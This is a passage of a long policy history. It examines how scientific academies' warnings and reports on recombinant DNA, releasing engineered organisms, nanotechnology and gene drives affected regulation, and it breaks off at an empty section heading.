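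Handler joined the opposition in his annual report to the academy. A May 1977 editorial, *Philip Handler on recombinant DNA research*, reproduces his argument. He had reluctantly concluded that some federal law was inevitable and perhaps desirable, mainly to end a draining debate and to stop states and cities from going further. But he thought the hazards existed "largely in the imaginations of a very small group of scientists". He wrote that bacteria constantly exchange genes in nature and that thousands of people handle dangerous microbes every day without starting epidemics. He criticized the Senate bills as better designed to prevent research than to promote it, and he wanted Congress to override local rules.

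Handler may well have been right about the biology, but his intervention was awkward for the academy. Its own committee had brought the hazard to the world's attention three years earlier, and he was now dismissing it in a president's report, without a new committee or a published review of the evidence. A legislator could reasonably have wondered whether the academy's advice was the committee's warning or Handler's dismissal of it.

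The best account of why the bills failed is *The Recombinant DNA Act*, an early 1978 memorandum by Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House health subcommittee. Zimmerman maintained that Congress, the White House, NIH and most scientists had agreed all along to use the NIH Guidelines as the safety standards. They disagreed about administration. Members of Congress proposed so many procedural amendments that the bills stalled, while the most vocal scientists, in his view, misunderstood how administrative law works.

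Zimmerman's alternative was a two-year stopgap that would have applied the Guidelines to companies, allowed inspections, set a civil penalty of $5,000 and created a commission to study the technology's longer-term uses. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, personally endorsed it. Universities lobbied hard for a clause overriding local rules, and environmental groups lobbied against one. By June 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, a House bill with a strong override had passed out of committee, but Kennedy's bill had no such clause.

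The government could also have acted without Congress. In 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, proposed that the health secretary extend the Guidelines to everyone under an existing power to control communicable disease. Signatories of the 1974 letter considered recommending the same in a follow-up they never published. The administration concluded that using the power this way would be legal but rejected the idea as a bad precedent.

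By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills, and none became law. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill after sustained opposition from scientists, while the feared accidents did not happen. Given Zimmerman's memorandum, it is hard to credit the outcome to scientists alone, and harder still to credit it to Handler, who had expected a law. Without a law, the industry that was about to take over the technique did not have to follow the Guidelines, which academic laboratories already followed.

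### What the scientists foresaw and what they left out

The 1974 committee was too pessimistic about the laboratory hazards. No recombinant DNA laboratory caused an epidemic, and no engineered *E. coli* spread cancer. By early 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. Specialists in infectious disease had also concluded that K-12, the weakened strain that most laboratories used, could not colonise a normal human gut and was very unlikely to become dangerous by acquiring foreign DNA. The National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*, an appendix to a 1989 report, describes many of the feared risks as "greatly overestimated or simply nonexistent".

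Caution may explain why nothing went wrong in the first few years, but it is a less convincing explanation for the years after that. The harms still did not appear after NIH loosened its rules in 1978 and moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern in January 1980, when it was funding more than 1,000 projects.

The committee also deserves some credit for how it was wrong. It named particular experiments, so later researchers could check its fears, and it never claimed to know that the danger was real. The organisers of Asilomar asked for continuous review, and NIH built a procedure for amendment into the Guidelines. Collingridge, who wanted governments to make decisions they could correct, could hardly have asked for more. (Distillations dates the end of the Guidelines as mandatory rules to 1981. That seems to be a mistake, since federal policy in 1986 still treated them as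 conditions on institutions with NIH funding, and NIH later extended them to gene drives.)

Asilomar's omissions now look worse than its errors. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) explains that they feared an alarmist reaction, though the reason they gave was that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered the subject. The Soviet Union had signed the convention and sent three scientists to Asilomar, but it was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA. The biologists at Asilomar could not have stopped that programme, but they could have told governments that a treaty without inspections was poor protection against the new technique.

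Human genetic engineering was also off the agenda, although much of the public thought the argument was about it. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a comparison of the German and American debates, describes how people saw the bacterial experiments as the start of the human engineering that writers had been predicting since the 1960s. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, concluded that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends". The academies' 1989 history is more favorable and describes a debate that broadened to social and ethical issues. The lawyers did raise those issues, but the meeting's plan was about containment.

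Commerce was missing too, as the gap in the Guidelines shows. The Guidelines did address environmental release, by prohibiting it. That delayed the problem but left NIH with no method for judging a release when somebody eventually proposed one.

### The 1987 and 1989 reports on releasing engineered organisms

NIH began to allow exceptions to the ban in 1978, and its committee soon received three requests for field tests. The third came in September 1982 from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They hoped to protect crops from frost by spraying plants with bacteria from which they had deleted the genetic information that helps ice form. NIH approved the test the following year. The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued, and in 1984 a federal court stopped the test because the NIH committee had not adequately considered the environmental effects.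 Biologists had designed the committee to judge laboratory safety, but it now had to assess ecological effects under a statute it had not been set up to apply.

The White House formed a working group in the spring of 1984 to decide which agencies should regulate biotechnology. The resulting *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (Office of Science and Technology Policy, 1986) concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate engineered foods and drugs, the Agriculture Department would regulate plants and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate microbial pesticides and various other microbes. Each agency would generally regulate an engineered product according to its use, as it would any other product. Congress held hearings but again passed no law specific to biotechnology.

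The National Academy of Sciences' two reports on the subject came after this decision. The first, *Introduction of Recombinant DNA-Engineered Organisms into the Environment*, was a short white paper commissioned by the academy's council and published in September 1987. It cites the Coordinated Framework and notes that the rules for engineered organisms were stricter than those for conventionally bred ones. The academy found no evidence of hazards unique to recombinant DNA techniques and judged the risks to be "the same in kind" as those of other organisms. It therefore concluded that regulators should assess the organism and the place where it would be released, not the method that produced it.

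In late 1988 the federal agencies' biotechnology committee asked for a fuller study, and the agencies paid for it. The National Research Council's *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* came out in September 1989. It repeated the 1987 principle and turned it into a procedure. A regulator should first ask whether scientists are familiar enough with the organism, the modification and the environment to judge the risk. The Council's committee warned that a familiar organism is not necessarily safe. If a proposed test closely resembles earlier ones that proved to carry negligible risk, it can go ahead under established practice. If not, the regulator should ask whether the researchers can confine the organism, and what would happen if it persisted or spread.

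The committee found that crops modified by molecular methods should pose risks no different from those of conventionally bred crops with similar traits. Its main environmental concern was that a modified plant might become a weed, but it considered this unlikely for highly domesticated crops. It was more cautious about microbes because scientists had less experience of releasing them.

The report covered field tests but not large-scale commercial growing, and it left out human health, economics and ethics, which farmers and shoppers were most likely to ask about. The committee described its work as primarily scientific and not about regulatory policy. But *Genetically Engineered Organisms Not Dangerous, Science Panel Finds*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that a committee member who was a Washington lawyer declared the existing laws adequate when the report was released. Rifkin dismissed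 the report as "politics, not science". The National Research Council had also seated employees of Monsanto and Pioneer Hi-Bred, two companies with an interest in easier field tests, on the plant subcommittee.

Officials used the 1989 report. In February 1992 the White House issued a policy on how agencies should use the discretion that existing statutes gave them over biotechnology products. The policy (Federal Register, 1992) cites the report page by page, restates five of its findings and derives its own principles "from these scientific observations". Few academy reports have an influence on policy that can be traced so clearly. But the policy went beyond the science by directing agencies to intervene only where the benefit of reducing a risk exceeded the cost of doing so, an economic test that the committee had not examined.

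The 1992 policy barely counts as uptake by the strict measure, because it guided agencies without creating any new legal duty. The academy also did not originate the policy's central idea, since the Food and Drug Administration had announced in 1984 that it would treat engineered products no differently from others. The reports gave the government scientific authority for a course it had already chosen and a workable test for field trials. This is close to what Weiss called tactical use, although the advice may have been sound. The framework lasted, and the Obama White House's *Update to the Coordinated Framework* proposed to revise it rather than replace it.

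### Whether self-regulation shut other people out

Susan Wright, who wrote *Molecular Politics* (1994), a history of genetic engineering policy, thinks the scientists' early start was the problem. In a recent statement quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, she calls Asilomar "an inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. She says this purpose made it essential for the organisers to keep future military, industrial and medical uses out of the discussion.

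The dates support part of Wright's account. Berg's committee asked for NIH guidelines in July 1974, and NIH had appointed a committee to write them four months before the Asilomar conference. Participants could argue about how strict the rules should be, but who would write them had already been decided. Wright's claim about the organisers' motives is harder to establish. They may have excluded the larger questions to protect NIH's role, or because four days were hardly enough to settle how to contain the bacteria.

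Krimsky and his colleagues on the Cambridge board made a related complaint in 1977, writing that "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not decide how to weigh the risks and benefits of the research. Around the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, in 2025, writers extended the complaint to the conference's influence. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), science policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that the conference may have made scientists less able to take global public concerns seriously. If so, scientists learned from Asilomar that they could satisfy the public by managing physical risk.

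Baltimore thinks things would have gone much worse without the letter and the conference, and that his colleagues came to agree. Berg admitted that "we bungled things" but was proud that they had built something. The scientists had gone public with a danger that nobody outside the field had noticed, invited journalists to watch them argue, and accepted delays to their own research. Watson, by contrast, regretted signing the letter. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that he campaigned against any legislation, convinced that the scientists had brought the public alarm on themselves.

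The critics are right that the scientists set the agenda, but the charge that they shut out legislators is overstated. Local government was not shut out at all, and Congress had two years to act but could not pass any of 16 bills, despite broad agreement on the standards.

Later events in Cambridge also suggest that the scientists had less reason to fear public control than they thought. When Biogen was looking for an American laboratory site in 1980, one of its investors warned against the city's rules. Scheffler found internal documents showing that the company still preferred Cambridge, partly because the dispute there was settled while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped to revive it and adapt it to manufacturing. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when 200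 residents turned out to question the plan and the city would not grant a permit. Both firms wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the ordinance can't be credited with attracting them, but it did not drive them away. By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston, now the world's densest biotechnology cluster, had their own rules.

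## Whether an early warning speeds up regulation: nanotechnology

The biologists who signed the 1974 letter had more influence over their field than anyone had over nanotechnology. When the British government asked its science and engineering academies about nanotechnology in 2003, companies were already putting nanoparticles in sunscreen, and most of the laws that might restrict them were European. The academies reported thirteen months later, before anyone was known to have been harmed and while the European Union was rewriting its chemicals law. Although the timing was about as good as it could have been, that law had no specific requirements for nanomaterials until 2018.

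### How size changes a material

The academies defined the nanoscale as from 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) down to about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the size of an atom. A nanoparticle is in this range in all three dimensions. A nanotube, usually a hollow fibre of carbon, is in this range in two dimensions and may be far longer in the third.

A solid reacts with its surroundings at its surface. For a given mass of solid spheres, the total surface area is inversely proportional to their diameter, so a gram of powder with grains 50 nanometres across has a thousand times the surface area of a gram with grains 50 micrometres across, about the width of a hair. Gold in a ring barely reacts with anything, but gold nanoparticles are useful catalysts. Gold particles about two nanometres across may also be harmful, because they can lodge in a groove of the DNA molecule.

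Small particles can probably also enter cells more easily than large ones. A long, stiff nanotube might share the three properties that make asbestos fibres dangerous. The fibres are thin enough to reach deep into the lung, too long for the lung's scavenger cells to swallow, and too durable to dissolve.

A substance that is safe as a coarse powder may not be safe as a nanoparticle, but chemicals law mostly classified substances by what they were made of, regardless of size. The academies thought most nanotechnologies posed no new risk, because the particles are usually fixed inside another material. They were concerned about deliberately manufactured free nanoparticles and nanotubes.

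### A report commissioned before the harm

Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, commissioned the study in June 2003. Michael Crichton had recently published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of murderous nanomachines, and Prince Charles had lent weight to fears of "grey goo" (runaway machines that consume the planet to copy themselves). Some campaigners wanted a moratorium, and Britain had just been through a bitter fight over genetically modified crops. The minister wrote in his foreword to HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005) that the aim was regulation that would address public concerns and still let the technology develop.

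Corporate Watch (2004), a campaigning research group, suspected that Sainsbury had already made up his mind and wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare nanotechnology safe. This would have been symbolic use in Weiss's sense. Corporate Watch pointed out that if that was the plan, it failed.

The task covered the science, the likely applications, the health, environmental, ethical and social implications, and the areas where the government should consider more regulation. An American committee might have struggled to get regulation into its statement of task. The working group included a philosopher, a social scientist and people from consumer and environmental organisations as well as scientists and engineers.

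The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* on 29 July 2004, with 21 recommendations. The twentieth called for independent reviews of what the government had done, and ministers agreed to hold them after two and five years. This was a shrewd request because it gave officials deadlines to account for their actions, and it is the main reason we now know how much the government spent.

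### Four recommendations and what the government did with them

The government's reply is dated February 2005, and ministers announced it to Parliament on 17 March (Hansard, 2005). They accepted much of the academies' reasoning and promised regulatory reviews, a research coordination group and a public dialogue. By October 2006 the academies were complaining that Britain had lost its early lead, in the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006), a progress report with the same title as the original. The Council for Science and Technology's *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007), the first of the promised reviews, largely agreed. The Council was the government's most senior science advisory body, but its review group was not entirely independent. It had co-opted Mark Welland, who had served on the academies' working group, and Ken Donaldson, a toxicologist whose field stood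 to gain from more funding. The review's spending figures came from the government.

The academies wanted the research councils, which distribute public money for science, to set up a centre to study how toxic free nanoparticles are, how long they persist and how people come into contact with them. They estimated the cost at £5–6 million a year for ten years. The government instead promised "an immediate programme of research" and created a coordination group, which could set priorities but had no money to award. To fund the research, the government relied on "responsive mode", in which academics propose their own projects and compete for grants.

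The Council found that over the previous five years the government had spent about £3 million on toxicology and on health and environmental effects, or £600,000 a year, roughly a tenth of what the academies had asked for. Some of those years came before the academies' report, so the figure only partly reflects the response to it, but the Council also found no substantial programme on the way. The trade department was spending £90 million over six years to help companies commercialise nanotechnology, and one research council was awarding about £40 million a year in grants for nanotechnology research. Measurement science, which regulators needed, had received about £10 million.

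The Council explained convincingly that testing whether a common industrial powder damages lungs is necessary but rarely original, so proposals to do it tend to lose to more exciting ones. A system that funds the best science will reject much of this work even when its criteria are applied correctly.

The academies were partly to blame for a smaller failure of the same kind. They asked for life-cycle assessments, which add up a product's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal, and recommended responsive-mode funding to develop the methods. The government followed that advice, but the Council found little progress.

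**Nanoparticles as new chemicals.** At the time, European law separated "existing" substances, which appeared on an official inventory, from new ones, which a company had to notify and test. Fullerenes, the football-shaped carbon molecules, were not on the inventory, so they counted as new. Titanium dioxide was on it, so a company could start selling its nanoparticles without notifying anyone. The academies recommended treating any chemical in nanoparticle or nanotube form as a new substance, both under the rules of the time and under REACH, the chemicals law that would replace them. They also wanted regulators to reconsider the thresholds that trigger testing once more was known about the toxicity of nanoparticles. REACH would apply only to companies making or importing at least a tonne of a substance a year, and a tonne contains a very large number of nanoparticles.

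The British government conceded that a tonne might not be the right trigger and thought additional rules for particular sectors were likely. But the text that European governments agreed in June 2006 made no special provision for nanomaterials, and neither did the final law, adopted on 18 December 2006. Companies could even register a nanoparticle with test results from larger particles of the same chemical, although the academies had warned against this inference.

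**Safety checks and labels for consumer products.** The academies wanted an official scientific committee to assess nanoparticle ingredients before they went on sale, and wanted ingredient lists to identify them. The government agreed that free manufactured particles should be assessed this way and said consumers should be able to make informed choices.

Such agreement could have little effect, as happened with zinc oxide in sunscreen. Before the academies reported, a European scientific committee had asked the industry for safety data on the very fine form. In 2006 the academies complained that, more than three years after that request, the committee apparently still had no data and the sunscreens were on sale. The companies submitted a dossier shortly before the Council published its review. The Royal Society knew of no progress on labelling, though by 2007 the British Standards Institution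 was drafting voluntary guidance.

Better labels would have helped industry too. In March 2006 about 100 Germans developed breathing trouble after using an aerosol sealant called Magic-Nano. Investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles.

**Releases into the environment.** Iron nanoparticles can break down pollutants in contaminated soil and groundwater. The academies recommended prohibiting such uses of free nanoparticles until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The government agreed that caution was needed but did not support a ban, and a review of environmental law concluded that regulators could not impose one without evidence of harm. Officials asked companies to avoid such releases, and in 2007 the Environment Agency knew of none in the United Kingdom. Companies and agencies elsewhere went ahead, and by 2009 researchers had counted 45 sites around the world.

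The voluntary approach worked less well when it asked companies to do something. In September 2006 the environment department launched a scheme for reporting data on nanomaterials. The industry association strongly supported it, but only three organisations submitted anything in the first quarter. When the scheme ended two years later, it had received about a dozen submissions.

Most of these cases met the same obstacle, a lack of research. The academies had warned of a possible hazard and said that research was needed to find out whether it was real. Regulators reviewed their powers, as the academies had also recommended, and several concluded that they could not judge whether the rules were adequate without that research. The government then failed to pay for it. An early warning almost always concerns an unproven hazard, so it helps a regulator little unless someone does the research to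 test it. Marchant's pacing problem, the inability of law to keep up with technology, explains only part of this, because the academies published almost 29 months before the European Union adopted REACH, which left legislators time to use the advice.

### When the rules became binding

The first European law to apply the academies' principle to a whole class of products was probably the food additives regulation of December 2008. If a manufacturer changes an approved additive's particle size, for example through nanotechnology, the law treats the result as a different additive that needs its own approval or specification. (Two months earlier, the European Commission had removed carbon and graphite from the list of substances exempt from registration under REACH, partly because the exemption might have covered nanoscale forms.)

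The cosmetics regulation of 30 November 2009 matches the report more closely. Companies must notify the Commission six months before selling most cosmetics that contain nanomaterials. If the Commission has doubts, it asks its scientific committee for an opinion. Ingredient lists must put "nano" in brackets after the name of any nanomaterial, almost exactly as the academies had proposed. The pre-market check is weaker than the academies wanted, because they called for a full assessment every time. The regulation's definition of nanomaterials also covers only those that are insoluble or persist in the body.

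REACH took much longer to change. In December 2018 the Commission amended the law's annexes, which list the data companies must submit. Since 1 January 2020, companies have had to describe the nanoforms of a substance they register and provide safety information relevant to those forms. The law still does not treat a nanoform as a new substance, and the one-tonne threshold remains, but a company can no longer assume that data on the coarse powder is enough. Britain left the European Union a month after the change took effect.

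If the cosmetics regulation counts as the first binding rule that clearly reflects the report, it took 64 months for the report to lead to a rule. If the food additives rule counts, it took 52. The cosmetics labels did not become compulsory until July 2013, almost nine years after the report was published. Rules for chemicals in general were adopted 172 months after the report and began to apply after 185 months. By comparison, the 1976 Guidelines on recombinant DNA took 23 months.

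### Whether the report caused them

The academies' influence on these laws is plausible but hard to trace. The British government had a vote in Brussels but did not secure nanomaterial provisions in REACH. Pressure to regulate nanomaterials came mainly from the European Parliament. In 2006 its industry committee suggested treating nanoparticles as new substances under REACH and reviewing the thresholds, as the academies had proposed. The Commission left nanomaterials out of its 2008 draft of the cosmetics law, and Parliament insisted on adding them. In April 2009 Parliament also rejected the Commission's view that existing legislation broadly covered the risks.

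Some Members of Parliament probably found these ideas in the British report, but they could also have found them elsewhere. The Commission's own scientific committee concluded in 2005 that the usual methods of risk assessment needed changing for nanoparticles. The insurer Swiss Re called for criteria based on specific hazards, and environmental groups wanted much more. The European laws also do not use the academies' definition.

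The evidence is better for conceptual use, meaning a change in how officials understood the subject. The academies insisted on the plural "nanotechnologies", because the field was a collection of unrelated techniques that worked at the same scale, and they distinguished free particles from fixed ones. British ministers and the Council for Science and Technology adopted both the plural and the distinction. The distinction matters more, because it allowed officials to worry about a few kinds of powder and fibre without treating computer chips as a toxic hazard. Qasim Chaudhry, a government scientist, recalled in 2009 that people had argued "again and again" that nanomaterials were no different from ordinary chemicals and needed no new tests. He thought the report had answered them.

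The report probably brought the labelling rules forward somewhat. There is much less reason to think it hastened the change to REACH, because by then regulators had fourteen years of other people's research to draw on.

### What the academies foresaw

The working group's best prediction was about nanotubes. Anthony Seaton, the lung disease specialist who wrote that part of the report, had no data on people who had inhaled them, so he reasoned by analogy with asbestos. This gave toxicologists a specific hypothesis to test. In 2008 Donaldson, Seaton and others put carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like that from long asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not.

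In this pilot study, the mice had not inhaled the nanotubes, and the researchers did not track whether the mice developed cancer. One of the people who raised the alarm had also helped run the study, but later work by others has mostly supported him. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified one kind of long, rigid nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on animal studies. It judged the evidence on other kinds insufficient. The academies were therefore right to warn of the hazard without extending the warning to every nanotube.

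The group was also right about grey goo, though this deserves less credit. Its physicists dismissed the idea from first principles, and there has been no reason to reopen the matter since. By 2004 Eric Drexler, the engineer who had introduced the phrase in the 1980s, was himself arguing that nanoscale manufacturing would not need self-replicating machines. Dismissing the idea was still useful, because it left room to discuss hazards that might actually occur.

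The group was less good at predicting products. Andrew Maynard, who had helped lead the US government's work on the risks of nanotechnology, pointed out that it did not foresee how widely companies would use nanoscale silver to kill bacteria in consumer goods. One American inventory of products sold as nanotechnology grew from 212 to 356 in eight months of 2006, though some of these were doubtful. British regulators decided that Samsung's "Silver Nano" washing machine released silver ions (single charged atoms), not nanoparticles. The omission of silver mattered because washing sends it down the drain, and the academies had expected the main concentrated releases to come from cleaning up polluted land.

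It is still difficult to judge how serious the overall danger was. In mid-2009 several experts said that nobody was known to have been harmed. Soon afterwards, Chinese doctors reported finding nanoparticles in the lungs of seven factory workers with severe lung damage, two of whom died. Other scientists thought the poorly ventilated room and the other chemicals in it were at least as likely to be responsible. No epidemic of nanoparticle disease has followed, but such disease could take decades to appear, as cancers from asbestos typically do.

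### What the people involved thought of it

Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement "upstream"?*, interviewed 24 people with a stake in the nanotechnology debate. "Upstream" engagement means involving the public before companies and governments have committed themselves. Most interviewees supported the inquiry, and many considered it upstream engagement because it had framed the subject broadly and heard from a wide range of people. They disagreed about what upstream engagement should involve. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon worried that officials who had wrongly blamed controversy on the public's ignorance of science would now make a similar mistake by blaming it on a lack of engagement exercises.

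Nick Pidgeon had been a member of the academies' working group, so he was studying the reception of his own report. Even so, the finding counts against the claim that academy committees always reduce public questions to physical risk, because this committee had a broad task and outsiders noticed that it did.

Physical risk dominated the debate anyway. Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009) collected reflections from 28 contributors on the report's fifth anniversary. One of them, the physicist Richard Jones, blamed the late start to toxicology research. Nobody could say whether the particles were safe, and that question crowded out discussion of the technologies' longer-term effects on society. If he was right, a government can narrow a debate by neglecting one of a committee's recommendations, even when the committee asked broad questions.

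The Forum had invited people who followed the subject closely, and most of them admired the report but were disappointed with the government. David Santillo of Greenpeace went through all 21 recommendations and commented "IF ONLY!" on full safety assessment and on labelling. An anonymous industry contributor listed nine strategies, surveys and consultations since 2004, wondered what good they had done, and claimed that other countries had built billion-dollar programmes on the report while Britain still had no strategy. Maynard thought many of the report's main recommendations could have been published again unchanged, and wrote that everyone knew about the report but nobody took the time to read it.

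Seaton disagreed with his own working group about research funding. He argued that a committee convened to study one issue will always want more research on it and will not compare it with everything else a funder has to consider. He thought a theoretical risk from nanoparticles was a small public health problem compared with pandemics, dementia, alcohol and air pollution. He still thought some action was justified. Employers could protect workers from airborne nanotubes without waiting for proof, and he suggested warning signs about "asbestos-like materials".

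He also thought much research had happened without the money. His group of toxicologists already had grants for work on asbestos and air pollution, and they worked together on the questions the report had raised without any specific funding for it. The European Union paid for several programmes, which he believed the report had encouraged. In this respect the academies influenced scientists more than the government that had asked for their advice.

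Seaton also believed that the report had prevented a repeat of the fight over genetically modified crops. That is possible, but Maynard noted that public awareness of nanotechnology was still low, which may be why there was no similar fight.

### The American reviews

A US nanotechnology act signed in December 2003 required the National Research Council to review the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, every three years. The first review, *A Matter of Size*, appeared in 2006. Congress had also asked for a study of molecular self-assembly, meaning building materials and devices molecule by molecule. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing would eventually achieve.

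Repeated scrutiny had some effect on research planning. In December 2008 another Council committee reviewed the government's plan for safety research and found that it lacked the basic elements of a strategy, such as clear goals and ways of measuring progress. The agencies published a fuller strategy in 2011. The Council reviewed the whole initiative again in 2013, 2016 and 2020.

But the act had asked the Council to review a research programme, so its advice went mainly to the people running it and much less to regulators. The Environmental Protection Agency did not issue its first general reporting rule for nanoscale chemicals until January 2017, more than ten years after the first review. The rule required companies to tell the agency what they already knew or could reasonably find out, but did not require them to test anything.

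## Who decides which questions a report asks: gene drives

The National Academies' 2016 study of gene drives had a much wider task than their nanotechnology reviews. Its sponsors wanted advice on ethics, law and public engagement as well as biology, which seems to address Jasanoff and Hurlbut's complaint that experts reduce public questions to physical risk. Within a day of publication, other critics objected that the committee had still missed the most important questions.

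### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals have their chromosomes in pairs and pass on one of each pair, so a gene on only one of the two reaches about half the offspring. A gene drive raises that share. The drives at the centre of the 2016 study use CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. If a mosquito inherits the drive from one parent, the drive cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the break by using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which copies the drive onto the cut chromosome. If this happens in the cells that produce eggs or sperm, almost all the offspring inherit the drive. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) puts the figure at more than 90%.

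The difference soon becomes large. Suppose a release leaves 1 in 100 mosquitoes in a population carrying an engineered gene on both chromosomes, mosquitoes mate at random, and the gene doesn't harm its carriers. Under ordinary inheritance, about 2% of the next generation carry the gene, nearly all of them on one chromosome, and the share stays at about 2% after that. With a perfect drive, a mosquito lacks the gene only if neither parent had it, so the share without the gene is the square of the previous generation's share. After *n* generations, the share of carriers is 1 − 0.99^(2^*n*).

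| Generation | Carriers under ordinary inheritance | Carriers with a perfect drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 4 | 2% | 15% |
| 6 | 2% | 47% |
| 8 | 2% | 92% |
| 9 | 2% | 99% |

Real drives would spread more slowly, because wild populations mix unevenly and most drives are imperfect or make their carriers less likely to survive or reproduce. Researchers mainly hope to use drives in two ways. A suppression drive shrinks a population, for instance by making females sterile. A replacement drive leaves the insects alive but changes them, perhaps so that they can no longer carry malaria.

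### A report on a technology one year old

Biologists had discussed the idea of gene drives since 1960, but they had no practical way to spread a chosen trait through a population until CRISPR gave them one. George Church's group made a drive in yeast in early 2015, and Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier published one in fruit flies that March. According to Innogen's *Tait and Kingiri Join U.S. Committee on Gene Drive Research* (2015), the academies had chosen committee members by the end of June and planned for the committee to start in July and report the following April. Two teams announced gene-drive mosquitoes in November and December, while the committee was at work.

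The National Academies published *Gene Drives on the Horizon* on 8 June 2016, two months late but only fifteen months after the fruit fly paper. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, thought this might be a speed record. The committee took about eleven months, so even counting the negotiations beforehand, the study is good evidence that academies can move quickly.

NIH and its separate charitable foundation requested the study, and an academy fund helped pay for it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, supported NIH's share. The Gates Foundation, already a major funder of gene drive research against malaria, supported the NIH foundation's share. DARPA told the committee that it was interested in beneficial uses and worried about malicious ones, according to the Nature Institute's *Potential Unintended Consequences of Gene-Drive Technology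 Require Extensive Risk Evaluations*.

Six of the committee's 16 members worked on ethics, law, policy or public disputes about science. One, Ann Kingiri, came from the African Centre for Technology Studies, and none worked for a company. The committee held a public workshop and 11 webinars, and examined seven case studies, including malaria mosquitoes, island mice and farm weeds.

The National Academies' statement of task covered ecological hazards, oversight in the United States and in poorer countries, and accidental and deliberate misuse. It also covered the legal, social and ethical issues in choosing release sites and "engaging those living in or near" them. It did not mention patents or military programmes. The committee could identify gaps that regulators might need to fill, but was not to propose specific new regulations.

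### Not ready for release

The committee found too little evidence to support releasing any gene-drive organism into the environment. Molecular biology had advanced faster than population genetics and ecology, so researchers could build a drive without knowing how it would affect a species or its predators. The committee still thought the possible benefits justified more laboratory work and "highly controlled field trials".

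The committee proposed that researchers proceed in phases, from preparation and laboratory work to field research, staged release, and finally surveillance after release. At checkpoints between phases, researchers and overseers would decide whether the results justified going on. Early phases would rely on physical barriers, such as large cages, and ecological ones, such as testing a tropical insect where the winter would kill it. The committee warned against relying on a "reversal drive", a second drive meant to undo the first, because it might have side effects and could not fully repair ecological damage.

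It also recommended a formal ecological risk assessment before any field test, including estimates of how likely particular harms and benefits were. As of May 2016, nobody had done one for a gene-drive organism.

The most unusual part was about the public. The committee distinguished communities near a possible release site, stakeholders with a direct professional or personal interest, and wider publics who take part in democratic decisions. It concluded that the results of engaging them "may be as crucial as the scientific outcomes" in deciding on a release. If so, a mosquito could pass every technical test and still not be released because people did not want it. The committee recommended that research institutions, funders and regulators establish clear policies on how public engagement would affect their decisions, but it did not say what should happen if a community refused.

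### The questions critics wanted answered

Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, published the best-known critique in The Guardian the day after the report came out. In *The National Academies’ Gene Drive study has ignored important and obvious issues*, he praised parts of the report, including its warning against release. But he counted four explosive issues (military use, commerce, food security and biodiversity) and thought the committee had dealt properly only with biodiversity.

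Thomas's best example was pigweed, a farm weed. The committee had considered a drive that would make it vulnerable to the herbicide Roundup, and noted that the drive might spread to a related plant that people in South America eat. Thomas complained that the committee did not discuss how much the drive might strengthen Monsanto, the maker of Roundup. Farm uses were plausible, since Harvard's patent application on gene drives listed more than 50 weeds and almost 200 herbicides. He also objected that the committee had ignored the Biological Weapons Convention and a UN treaty against hostile modification of the environment.

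Greely, who liked the report better, confirmed much of this. He found that patents got little more than a sentence and that the pages on security seemed to be about terrorists, not ordinary armed forces. He thought both omissions were less serious than Thomas did. The neglect of private law troubled him more, because a neighbour's lawsuit can stop a release or make it ruinously expensive. He also thought the advice on American regulation was vague, because the committee had asked the government to clarify which agency was responsible for what without suggesting an answer.

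Other critics asked who would get to say no to gene drive research. The committee expected much of the field research to take place in low- and middle-income countries, though it preferred countries that already had the scientists and regulators to supervise it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Disappointing NAS Gene Drive Report* argued that if the technology could help poorer countries, the impetus should come from them. It also noted that the stakeholders did not seem to include the campaign groups that had raised concerns. Under the committee's recommendation, researchers and funders would still choose the sites, though they would take a community's values into account.

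Kevin Esvelt, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene drives, had a more basic objection. He told The New York Times that the committee wrongly assumed a contained field trial could be safe, when any release of a drive might spread it around the world. The example above supports his concern, because starting with 1 carrier in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 would delay the spread by only about seven generations. This matters for phased testing, which is useful only if researchers can stop at the end of each phase.

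### What the committee could answer

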